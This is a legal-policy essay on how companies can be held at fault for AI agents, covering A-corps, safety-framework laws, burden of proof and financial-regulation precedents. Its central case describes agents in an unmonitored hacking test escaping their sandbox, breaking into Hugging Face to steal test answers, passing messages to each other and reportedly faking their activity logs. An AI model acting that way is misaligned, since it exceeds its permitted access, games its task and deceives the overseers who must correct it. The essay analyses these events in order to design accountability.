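In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how to identify who is behind an agent. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to do this.

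Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects each action by an AI agent to a human who can answer for it, from thick identity, which separates agents by their goals so that the law can influence the agents directly.

They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to address both. It is a legal entity that AI agents run and humans own, and the owners' names are disclosed. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AI manager holds a secure digital key and can issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100. Whatever an agent does with the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp cannot argue that the agent exceeded its authority. The agents need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, which should give them a reason to avoid damages.

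An A-corp could partly solve the problem with the associated person test. If the delivery agent belonged to an A-corp that worked for C, a legal person would be performing services for C. The law would still need a way to decide whether the A-corp had committed an offence, including whether it had any mental state the offence requires.

The proposal would work less well for the break-in at D's warehouse. An agent would show its credentials when it booked a slot, but it could log in with a stolen password without showing them. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate the A-corp has legally "done nothing", so the proposal seems to leave out the acts an agent has most reason to hide.

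Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so C's owners could put a dangerous agent in an A-corp with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners directly liable in some cases, and say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. They defend limited liability partly by arguing that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody.

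An A-corp would also identify the agent's owner, but would not show whether A or B had built it badly. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registry for AI agents, would record which company controls each layer of a system, from the underlying model to the finished product. They argue that registering a deployed agent to one company should not make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. In the warehouse case, this record would help D find A and B as well as C, but a court would still have to examine how each company had handled the risk.

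## The fault test: what a well-organized AI developer would do, and who must prove it

Once a court knows which companies were involved with an agent, it has to judge how well each of them handled the risk. The statutes provide little detail. The British and Swiss laws, for example, make liability depend on whether a company's precautions were reasonable, but they do not list any precautions. Most of the detail comes from government guidance written for bribery and fraud cases.

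### What officials look for

The UK Home Office's November 2024 guidance on the fraud offence has six principles: commitment from the top of the company, risk assessment, procedures proportionate to the risk, due diligence on the people who act for the company, communication and training, and monitoring and review. A company can depart from the guidance and still have reasonable procedures, or follow every suggestion and still lack them because it ignored a risk specific to its own business. But the Home Office says a company that never assessed its risks will rarely have acted reasonably.

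The Home Office recommends assessing opportunity, motive and rationalization, three conditions that tend to accompany fraud. An AI developer could assess an agent in almost the same way. Opportunity would cover the passwords, tools and network connections the agent can access. The closest thing to a motive is whatever the task rewards, so an agent that scores only by producing a hidden answer would gain from stealing it. The developer can look for rationalization in the agent's written reasoning, which is more direct evidence than fraud investigators usually have.

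The controls then have to match the risk. A company whose agent drafts a newsletter may need little more than someone to read it before it goes out. A laboratory that removes the safety filters from a model that is good at hacking needs strong containment, live monitoring, and someone with the authority to stop the test at any hour. The Home Office accepts that a company may sometimes reasonably decide against a precaution, but expects it to record the decision and who authorized it. In a trial over an AI agent, that record could matter more than any policy document, because it would show whether anyone had weighed the danger.

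American prosecutors use a longer list of questions, the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Under respondeat superior, a company's precautions do not affect its guilt, but they affect whether prosecutors charge it and what penalty they seek. Prosecutors ask whether a compliance program is well designed, whether the company gives it enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They also ask whether the company spends far more on technology for finding business than on technology for detecting risk, a question that seems especially relevant to AI laboratories.

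In September 2024 the department added questions for prosecutors to ask about companies that use AI. The questions cover who is accountable for the technology, what standard of human decision-making the company compares it with, whether the company tests that it works as intended, and how quickly the company can detect and correct an AI decision that conflicts with the company's values. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, its alarm went off eight days after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

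Both governments care more about what a company does than about what it has written down. A good control therefore counts for little if the company does not use it on its most dangerous work, as with OpenAI's monitors.

These documents identify the subjects a court should examine, but they don't specify how well a developer must handle each one. A judge who knows that a developer needed "proportionate" containment still does not know how strong a sandbox should have been in July 2026.

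### Holding a developer to its own rules

One possible benchmark is the developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing models and limiting dangerous ones. A framework has an advantage as evidence because people who understood the technology wrote it before anything went wrong.

California already enforces frameworks in this way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company:

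- decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it does if so;
- uses outside assessors;
- identifies and responds to serious incidents;
- manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight;
- makes sure that its staff carry all this out.

The law also requires the company to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what it is doing about them. Directors and officers must normally see the reports every quarter. An Australian court assessing negligence would ask much the same questions about how information moves inside the company.

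SB 53 does not specify how safe a developer must be. The California Assembly noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill prescribed no particular standards for safety plans. Ziosi and others (2026) defend this approach in a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Under this approach, the state therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks their claims.

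Even checking whether a developer has followed its own safety framework can be hard, as a dispute in September 2026 shows. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6, in preview and in full, and later GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, counts at least three violations.

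OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the break-in at Hugging Face had made most topical. If that is right, OpenAI's defence covers hacking risk but not loss of control, which matters most here.

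A rule that binds companies to their own promises also gives them an incentive to promise less. After this dispute, a lawyer advising OpenAI might well suggest replacing the tiers with a sentence about considering risks as appropriate. A court could reduce that incentive by treating a developer's framework as the minimum it expects, and by counting a vague framework against the company that wrote it. The Home Office takes a similar position on fraud, where complying with another regulatory regime does not automatically mean that a company has reasonable procedures.

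Frameworks under SB 53 also address only catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A developer might follow its framework and still have done nothing to stop an agent from wrecking a warehouse's booking system.

### Penalties and enforcement in the states

In California, a developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is unlikely to change its release schedule.

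New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could eventually give courts an outsider's yearly opinion on whether a company does what its framework says, which neither California nor New York will produce.

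California's November suit against OpenAI relies mainly on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute in the caption, and does not name SB 53. But much of it reads like an accusation of organizational fault. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", describes the test environment as flawed, and alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs, broke its own policies and had a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

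The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the roughly 700 attacking agents counted as one, each defendant would owe about $1.75 million. If the court instead counted each Californian who saw a misleading safety statement, the total could be far larger. Bonta also wants a court order ending the practices, which might affect OpenAI's testing more than the money would. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

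California officials now want firmer standards. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November, his office announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

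### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

A court could more easily judge a company's organization if the law required the company to report its failures. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by Lawfare, that the break-in at Hugging Face arguably did not have to be reported.

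California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophe. Nobody was physically injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind could apply, and it has three elements.

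First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might equally have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence has since become stronger. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR's report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

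Second, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

The third element is the hardest to meet. The deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a theft of test answers is far less serious than 50 deaths. One could reply that the risk lies in what the same behaviour could do elsewhere, such as inside a hospital's network. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the statute requires the incident to show that a disaster on that scale has become materially more likely, and reasonable people could disagree about whether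 this one shows that.

California's emergency office, which receives the reports, reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings on the logs more than two weeks later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

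Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe until someone investigates it, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. They would make companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose a security failure, even if no one was hurt. They also want more attention to models that companies use only internally, since these are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

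Even a report of a qualifying incident would have given California little information. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. A prosecutor could not reconstruct a company's chain of command from those details.

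The reporting rules should not determine whether a company was at fault, because a badly organized company can cause an incident too small to report, and a company can report a disaster that no sensible precaution would have prevented.

### The European code of practice

The EU gives more detail on how a developer should run itself. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, describes how developers of the most capable models can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

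The safety chapter of the code covers the same four dangers as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Its most useful part for judging organizational fault is the commitment on responsibility. Signatories promise to say who oversees systemic risk, who is responsible for managing it in each part of the business, who supports and monitors those people, and who independently checks the result. They also promise to give these people enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. A court could compare those promises with what happened to the message that one of OpenAI's teams should have passed on in May.

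The Act itself requires developers to track and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

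OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. That does not prove the law required it to, since the publicity gave OpenAI good reasons to inform its regulator anyway. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the attack.

A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. However, the code was not written to define criminal fault, and much of it leaves developers to choose and justify their own thresholds and safeguards. It is still the best available description of a well-organized AI developer, because it covers the whole process from assessment to response and did not come from a single company. It would be less persuasive against a company that declined to sign, such as Meta, though a court could ask what that company did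 instead.

### Who has to prove it

A benchmark is less useful to a prosecutor who cannot find out whether the company met it. British failure-to-prevent laws solve this problem by making the company prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were good enough, so the company loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Italy is moving the other way. On 4 August 2026 its cabinet approved a bill to reform Decree 231, largely following the Ministry of Justice's working group. The draft text, *Revisione della disciplina della responsabilità amministrativa delle persone giuridiche*, requires the prosecution to prove organizational fault. A company would be liable only if its failure to adopt a suitable organizational model, or to apply one effectively, had caused the offence or made it easier. The prosecutor would have to name the specific failings in the charge. If the evidence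 were missing, insufficient or contradictory, the judge would have to acquit.

The bill also removes the presumption against the company when a senior person commits an offence, as Il Sole 24 Ore notes in *Modelli 231 idonei se rispettano le linee guida associative*. The courts had already relaxed this presumption, so the bill partly writes existing practice into the statute. A company found not to be at organizational fault would still lose any profit it made from the offence.

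None of this is law yet. The bill still had to go through the main parliamentary stages on 7 August 2026, when the law firm LCA summarized it in *Le novità del progetto di riforma della responsabilità amministrativa da reato*.

The change could matter a great deal for AI developers, because they hold nearly all the evidence. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These are one side's allegations, but if they are even roughly right, a prosecutor who had to describe each organizational failing in the charge would have very little evidence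 to start with.

Outside investigators cannot be relied on to supply the missing evidence either. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour in detail, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Organizational fault depends on how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, and how well it had investigated and repaired the problem, but according to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine these questions.

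There are good reasons not to make a company prove its own innocence. A conviction carries a stigma that a regulatory fine does not, and in most criminal trials the state has to prove every part of the offence. A company that bears the burden of proof may also plead guilty or settle because a trial is too risky, even if its precautions were sound. A sensible compromise would leave the final burden on the prosecution but require the company to produce its risk assessments and records of its monitoring and decisions. If it had none or refused to show them, the court could infer that its precautions were inadequate. Italy's highest court took a step in this direction in the ThyssenKrupp case, when it expected the company to present its own account of its controls.

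Another part of the bill that bears on AI agents would keep a company liable when its bad organization is the reason the human offender lacked culpability and so escaped punishment. The Swiss courts acquitted Swiss Post because its clerks did not know enough to be guilty. Under the Italian bill, a prosecutor could argue that the clerks were ignorant because the company had never told them to ask. The same argument might apply to the OpenAI staff who restarted the hacking tests in July without learning what colleagues had seen. That would still be a stretch, because the law would have to treat those employees as the offenders in a break-in that the agents chose by themselves.

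The other part would require the court, when judging whether a model was suitable, to consider whether it followed trade association guidelines, accepted technical standards and good practice, provided that these were adequate to prevent the offence. The court would also presume that any model following association guidelines contains everything the decree requires. The association must send its guidelines to the Ministry of Justice, which has 30 days to comment.

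If AI developers formed such an association, they would help write the test for their own fault. The bill limits the damage in two ways. The presumption covers the contents of the organizational model, so a prosecutor could still show that the company had not applied it. A judge could also disregard a guideline that was never adequate to prevent the offence. After July 2026, for example, a judge ought to disregard a guideline that left internal tests unmonitored.

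Under a separate rule for foreign companies, the judge would have to consider the organizational rules of the company's home country and decide whether they are equivalent in practice. An American laboratory could cite California's SB 53. But that law lets each company choose its own precautions, so compliance would be almost no evidence that those precautions were suitable, and the laboratory would have to defend them to the Italian judge.

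Under the bill, a company that already had a working model before the offence could also ask the judge for time to repair its weaknesses, undo the harm and hand over the profit. If it did all this on time, it would no longer face the charge. For serious offences it could use the procedure twice. A laboratory could therefore apply after a bad failure only if it already had a real safety program.

### Hindsight and unsettled standards

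Under both the British and the Italian approach, a court must judge precautions after they have failed, which people do badly. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group of participants whether a city should take a precaution against a flood. They told others that the flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, while most of the second group found the same decision negligent. Warning people about hindsight made little difference.

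People could make the same mistake when judging the break-in at Hugging Face. Any expert can now explain that agents might use a shared system to leave each other messages, but far fewer would have listed this risk in April.

To give defendants some protection from hindsight, courts should judge each decision by what the company knew, or would have known if it had looked, on the day it made the decision. The company's own documents are the best evidence of this. That is another reason to value a safety framework, because a developer that breaks its own published rule cannot complain that the court invented the precaution afterwards. Courts could also have experts assess the design of a test before they learn how it ended.

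Courts should also be careful about using a developer's later repairs as evidence of fault. After the break-in, OpenAI wrote that it needed to strengthen its "cyber protections during evaluation time and monitoring during internal testing", KQED reported. If courts treated such statements, or the repairs that follow, as admissions of fault, companies would publish less and perhaps repair less. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later safety measures to prove negligence, though such measures can show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

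The hindsight objection is weaker when the developer had warnings before the harm occurred. A judge can ask why a company resumed a test days after its agents had escaped from it, even without knowing about the Hugging Face incident.

The second objection is that nobody has settled what good practice is. Engineers disagree about how to contain a model that can find unknown software flaws, and a precaution that worked for one model may be useless against the next. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed break-ins by their own models, so OpenAI can argue that it was no worse organized than its competitors.

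American judges considered a version of this argument in 1932, in the *T. J. Hooper* case. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution. The same reasoning would stop AI developers from lowering the standard together. That danger is real, since, according to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many leading developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

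Reading an agent's logs is comparable to using the radio. It was available, it cost little compared with the tests, and OpenAI was already doing it elsewhere. Whether the sandbox should have been stronger is less certain, because it is unclear what an expert would have recommended at the time. A fair court would therefore be stricter about supervision, escalation and the power to stop a test, which resemble problems that other industries solved long ago, and more forgiving about technical defences that nobody yet knew how to build.

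### The questions for July 2026

Arnold and Llerena listed what the public still needed to learn about the break-in, and OpenAI's later report supplied some of that information. A court applying the test of reasonable organization to the incident would probably ask the following questions.

- **Did anyone assess the risk of this particular test?** OpenAI knew that the models were good at hacking, because that was what it was measuring. The court would want to see an assessment that dealt with the models and the missing filters together.
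- **Was the sandbox strong enough for these models?** The agents used previously unknown flaws, which favours OpenAI. On the other hand, a company that tests whether a model can break software should expect it to try the software that contains it.
- **What did the instructions and the scoring reward?** If agents could gain by finding the answers anywhere, OpenAI had given them a reason to leave. If the instructions clearly ruled that out, the behaviour was harder to foresee.
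- **Who decided not to monitor the tests, and why?** A recorded decision with a reason behind it would help OpenAI, even if the reason turned out to be wrong. An oversight would not.
- **Where did the warning from late May go?** The court would follow it from the team that saw the message board to the people who could have stopped the tests, and find out where it got lost.
- **Who approved the restart after 5 July?** This may be the most damaging question, because by then the danger was no longer theoretical. The court would ask what those people knew and whether any rule required them to find out more.
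- **Would better organization have made a difference?** OpenAI's own estimate of what its improved monitoring would have caught suggests that it would, though the defence could answer that hindsight had shaped those monitors.
- **How quickly did OpenAI find out, and from whom?** OpenAI's account starts with its own alarm on 19 July, but Bonta's complaint says the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The internal records should settle which is right.
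- **Did OpenAI follow its own policies?** Bonta alleges that it did not. If he can identify a written rule that would have required monitoring or a halt, the court will have a benchmark that OpenAI chose itself.
- **Was this one failure or one of many?** A single escape can happen to a careful laboratory. If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, the court would need to know how many of those incidents came before July, how serious they were, and what the company changed after each one.

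## Companies already punished for poor control of automated systems

Regulators have punished several companies for failing to control automated systems, without showing that anyone meant to break the law. None of the systems was an AI agent, and most followed fixed instructions. But the regulators asked whether each company had organized itself to catch a machine's mistakes, and the Hugging Face break-in raises much the same question.

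The four closest cases were all civil or regulatory actions, which are easier to bring than prosecutions under laws like the *Bribery Act 2010*. All four settled, so no court has tested the regulators' views of fault in a contested case.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The problem began on one of eight servers, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets.

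Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. When 212 customer orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled.

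The market access rule of 2010 required Knight, as a broker with direct access to an exchange, to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, including sending mistaken orders. The SEC therefore had to show that Knight's controls fell short of that standard. It found that no procedure required a second person to check the installation, and that nothing compared the orders leaving the software with the orders coming in. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While they searched for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse.

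The SEC called Knight's violations "willful", which in securities law means only that a person knows what he is doing, whether or not he knows he is breaking a rule. It also applied the word to Knight's breaches of the short-selling rules. Many of the unintended orders sold shares that Knight neither owned nor had arranged to borrow, and the software had not marked them as short sales. Nobody at Knight had chosen to make those sales, but the SEC treated them as the company's own violations. Mihailis Diamantis proposes something similar for AI, though the case is weak authority for his view because Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

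Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticized it for making only the changes needed to prevent the same problem. OpenAI's staff responded similarly on 5 July 2026, when they repaired a damaged system and the hacking tests resumed.

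Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and how it developed software. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first case under the market access rule.

### Commonwealth Bank

In May 2012 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them instantly. Anyone could deposit cash anonymously and transfer it abroad immediately, which made the machines useful to money launderers. Australian law requires banks to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within 10 business days.

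The bank's software was supposed to send these reports automatically. But the bank introduced a new transaction code for cash deposits, and nobody updated the software to recognize it. Between November 2012 and September 2015 the bank missed the deadline for 53,506 reports, about 95% of those due for the machines. It found out only when AUSTRAC pointed out anomalies in its reporting.

The bank and AUSTRAC agreed on a penalty of A$700 million, which Justice Yates approved in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018). Only A$125 million of this was for the late reports. The rest covered several other failures:

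- A$180 million for not properly assessing and controlling the risks of the machines;
- A$170 million for poor monitoring of 80 customers;
- A$125 million for late or missing reports of suspicious activity;
- A$100 million for a data error that disrupted automated monitoring on 778,370 accounts.

For the late cash reports, AUSTRAC only had to show that a report was due and that the bank had missed the deadline. The judge accepted that none of the bank's breaches was deliberate, but the bank was still liable.

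The A$180 million part may be the most useful precedent for AI developers. The law required the bank to adopt an anti-money-laundering program and follow it. The program had to require a risk assessment of any new technology before the bank used it, and the bank admitted that it failed to comply with that part of the program 14 times. California's SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. But the Australian rules also specified what the program had to achieve, and the maximum penalty averaged A$17 million per breach, compared with $1 million in California.

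### Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of shares, but typed the figure into the wrong box and created an order to sell $444 billion. A window showed 711 lines of warnings, only 18 of them visible at a time, and the trader could dismiss most of them without scrolling down. Automatic limits stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell the shares in small pieces over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

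Two British regulators fined the company a total of about £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, checks whether large ones are financially sound.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) relies partly on a principle that a firm must take "reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively", and failing to do so is almost a definition of organizational fault. The FCA also found breaches of a duty of skill, care and diligence, and of a more specific rule requiring trading systems to have effective controls against mistaken orders.

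The best evidence against Citigroup was that its New York desk had had an automatic limit on the total size of such orders since 2013, while the equivalent London desk had none. The company could hardly argue that regulators had thought of this precaution only afterwards. OpenAI has a similar weakness, because it was already monitoring many of its training runs when it left its hacking tests unmonitored.

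Citigroup's human monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. Software filtered out most of the alerts that another team should have seen. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The FCA classified the breaches as negligent or inadvertent, which counted in Citigroup's favour when the regulator assessed their seriousness but was no defence. The trader made a typing error, which is not a crime, so a failure-to-prevent offence would not have applied. The regulators could act because the company itself had a duty to have proper controls.

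### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in some of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the system matched a customer to an image in the company's database, employees received an alert on their phones. Most entries came with an instruction for staff to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

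The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued in December 2023. According to the complaint (FTC, 2023), thousands of the matches were wrong. One image produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

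The duty here was much broader than in the financial cases. American law prohibits unfair business practices, and the FTC had to show that Rite Aid's practice met three conditions:

- it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it.

None of these conditions concerns anyone's state of mind. The FTC's case rested on missing precautions. The agency did not need to prove recklessness, although an official called Rite Aid's conduct "reckless" in its press release. Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, had barely trained its staff to expect errors, and had kept images in the database after they repeatedly produced false matches. Employees did not record the outcome of about two-thirds of alerts over one period, so the company could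 not tell how often the system was wrong.

Rite Aid bought its facial recognition technology from two suppliers, and both had warned that matches might be inaccurate. The FTC sued only Rite Aid and its subsidiary, and used the warnings as evidence that the two companies should have tested the system. A developer's disclaimer might likewise increase the responsibility of a company that deploys an AI agent.

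Rite Aid settled without paying a fine. The FTC's order bans the company from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms developed from them. These remedies suited a company that was already in bankruptcy proceedings and might have struggled to pay a fine. They could be even more powerful against an AI laboratory, since losing a model could cost it far more than most fines.

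### How the penalties compared with the harm

| Company | Penalty | Measured harm | Penalty relative to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | $12 million | $460 million, lost by Knight itself | 2.6% |
| Commonwealth Bank (late cash reports only) | A$125 million | A$624.7 million in cash reported late, including A$17.5 million linked to money-laundering investigations | 20% of all the cash, or about seven times the linked sum |
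| Citigroup | £61.6 million | $48 million, or about £38 million at the time, lost by Citigroup itself | About 160% |
| Rite Aid | No fine | Thousands of false matches, with no value in money | None |

The ratios for Knight and Citigroup can mislead, because the measured losses fell on the companies themselves. Other investors gained or lost by trading at distorted prices, but the regulators did not total their losses. Knight's own loss was 38 times its penalty, so brokers had a strong reason to improve their controls even without the fine. An AI laboratory has a weaker incentive of this kind, because when its agents break into another company's computers, much of the loss falls on the victim.

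The British regulators calculated their fines from revenue rather than measured loss, though they also considered the harm. The FCA started with 15% of the revenue that the relevant trading desks had earned since 2013, because it took that revenue as a sign of the harm the failures caused or could have caused. It chose the percentage after considering factors including Citigroup's loss and the brief fall in share indices. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority started with 25% of one year's revenue from a similar part of the business. Both regulators then made reductions, including 30% for settling early. This method could suit AI incidents that were very dangerous but happened to cause little damage.

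The Commonwealth Bank case shows how much a penalty can depend on the way a court counts violations. The bank filed 53,506 reports late, and at up to A$17 million each, the penalty could in theory have reached about A$900 billion. The parties instead proposed a single penalty for all of them, and the judge agreed. In California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could similarly argue that the roughly 700 attacking agents resulted from one failure.

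### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under the control of its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, notes that an operator was sitting in the driver's seat. According to Jones Day (2019), police reported that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone in the minutes before the crash.

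Uber had disabled the car's automated braking system to reduce erratic behaviour and relied on the driver to intervene (Meyer, 2019), which made the driver's attention essential. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the safety board's finding that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency". Automation complacency is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board found that Uber's failure to guard against it had contributed to the crash.

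In March 2019 Sheila Sullivan Polk, the county attorney reviewing the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day notes that her office gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

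Without knowing Polk's reasons, nobody can be sure that a law on organizational fault would have changed her decision. But she was considering criminal charges against a company for one death, whereas the SEC could rely on a rule about how brokers must control their software. The safety board can investigate and make recommendations but cannot punish anyone, though its findings about Uber would have been strong evidence under a comparable rule for companies that test self-driving cars.

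The case also suggests how companies that use AI agents might shift blame onto employees. A company could have an employee approve hundreds of an agent's actions an hour, far too many to check properly. If something went wrong, that employee would be the obvious person to prosecute, even though the company had designed a job nobody could do well.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of this responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the driving system. A car may legally drive itself only if the government has authorized it, after finding that it can do so safely and lawfully without a person watching the road. Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. That company must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent, and has general responsibility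 for keeping the car up to the required standard.

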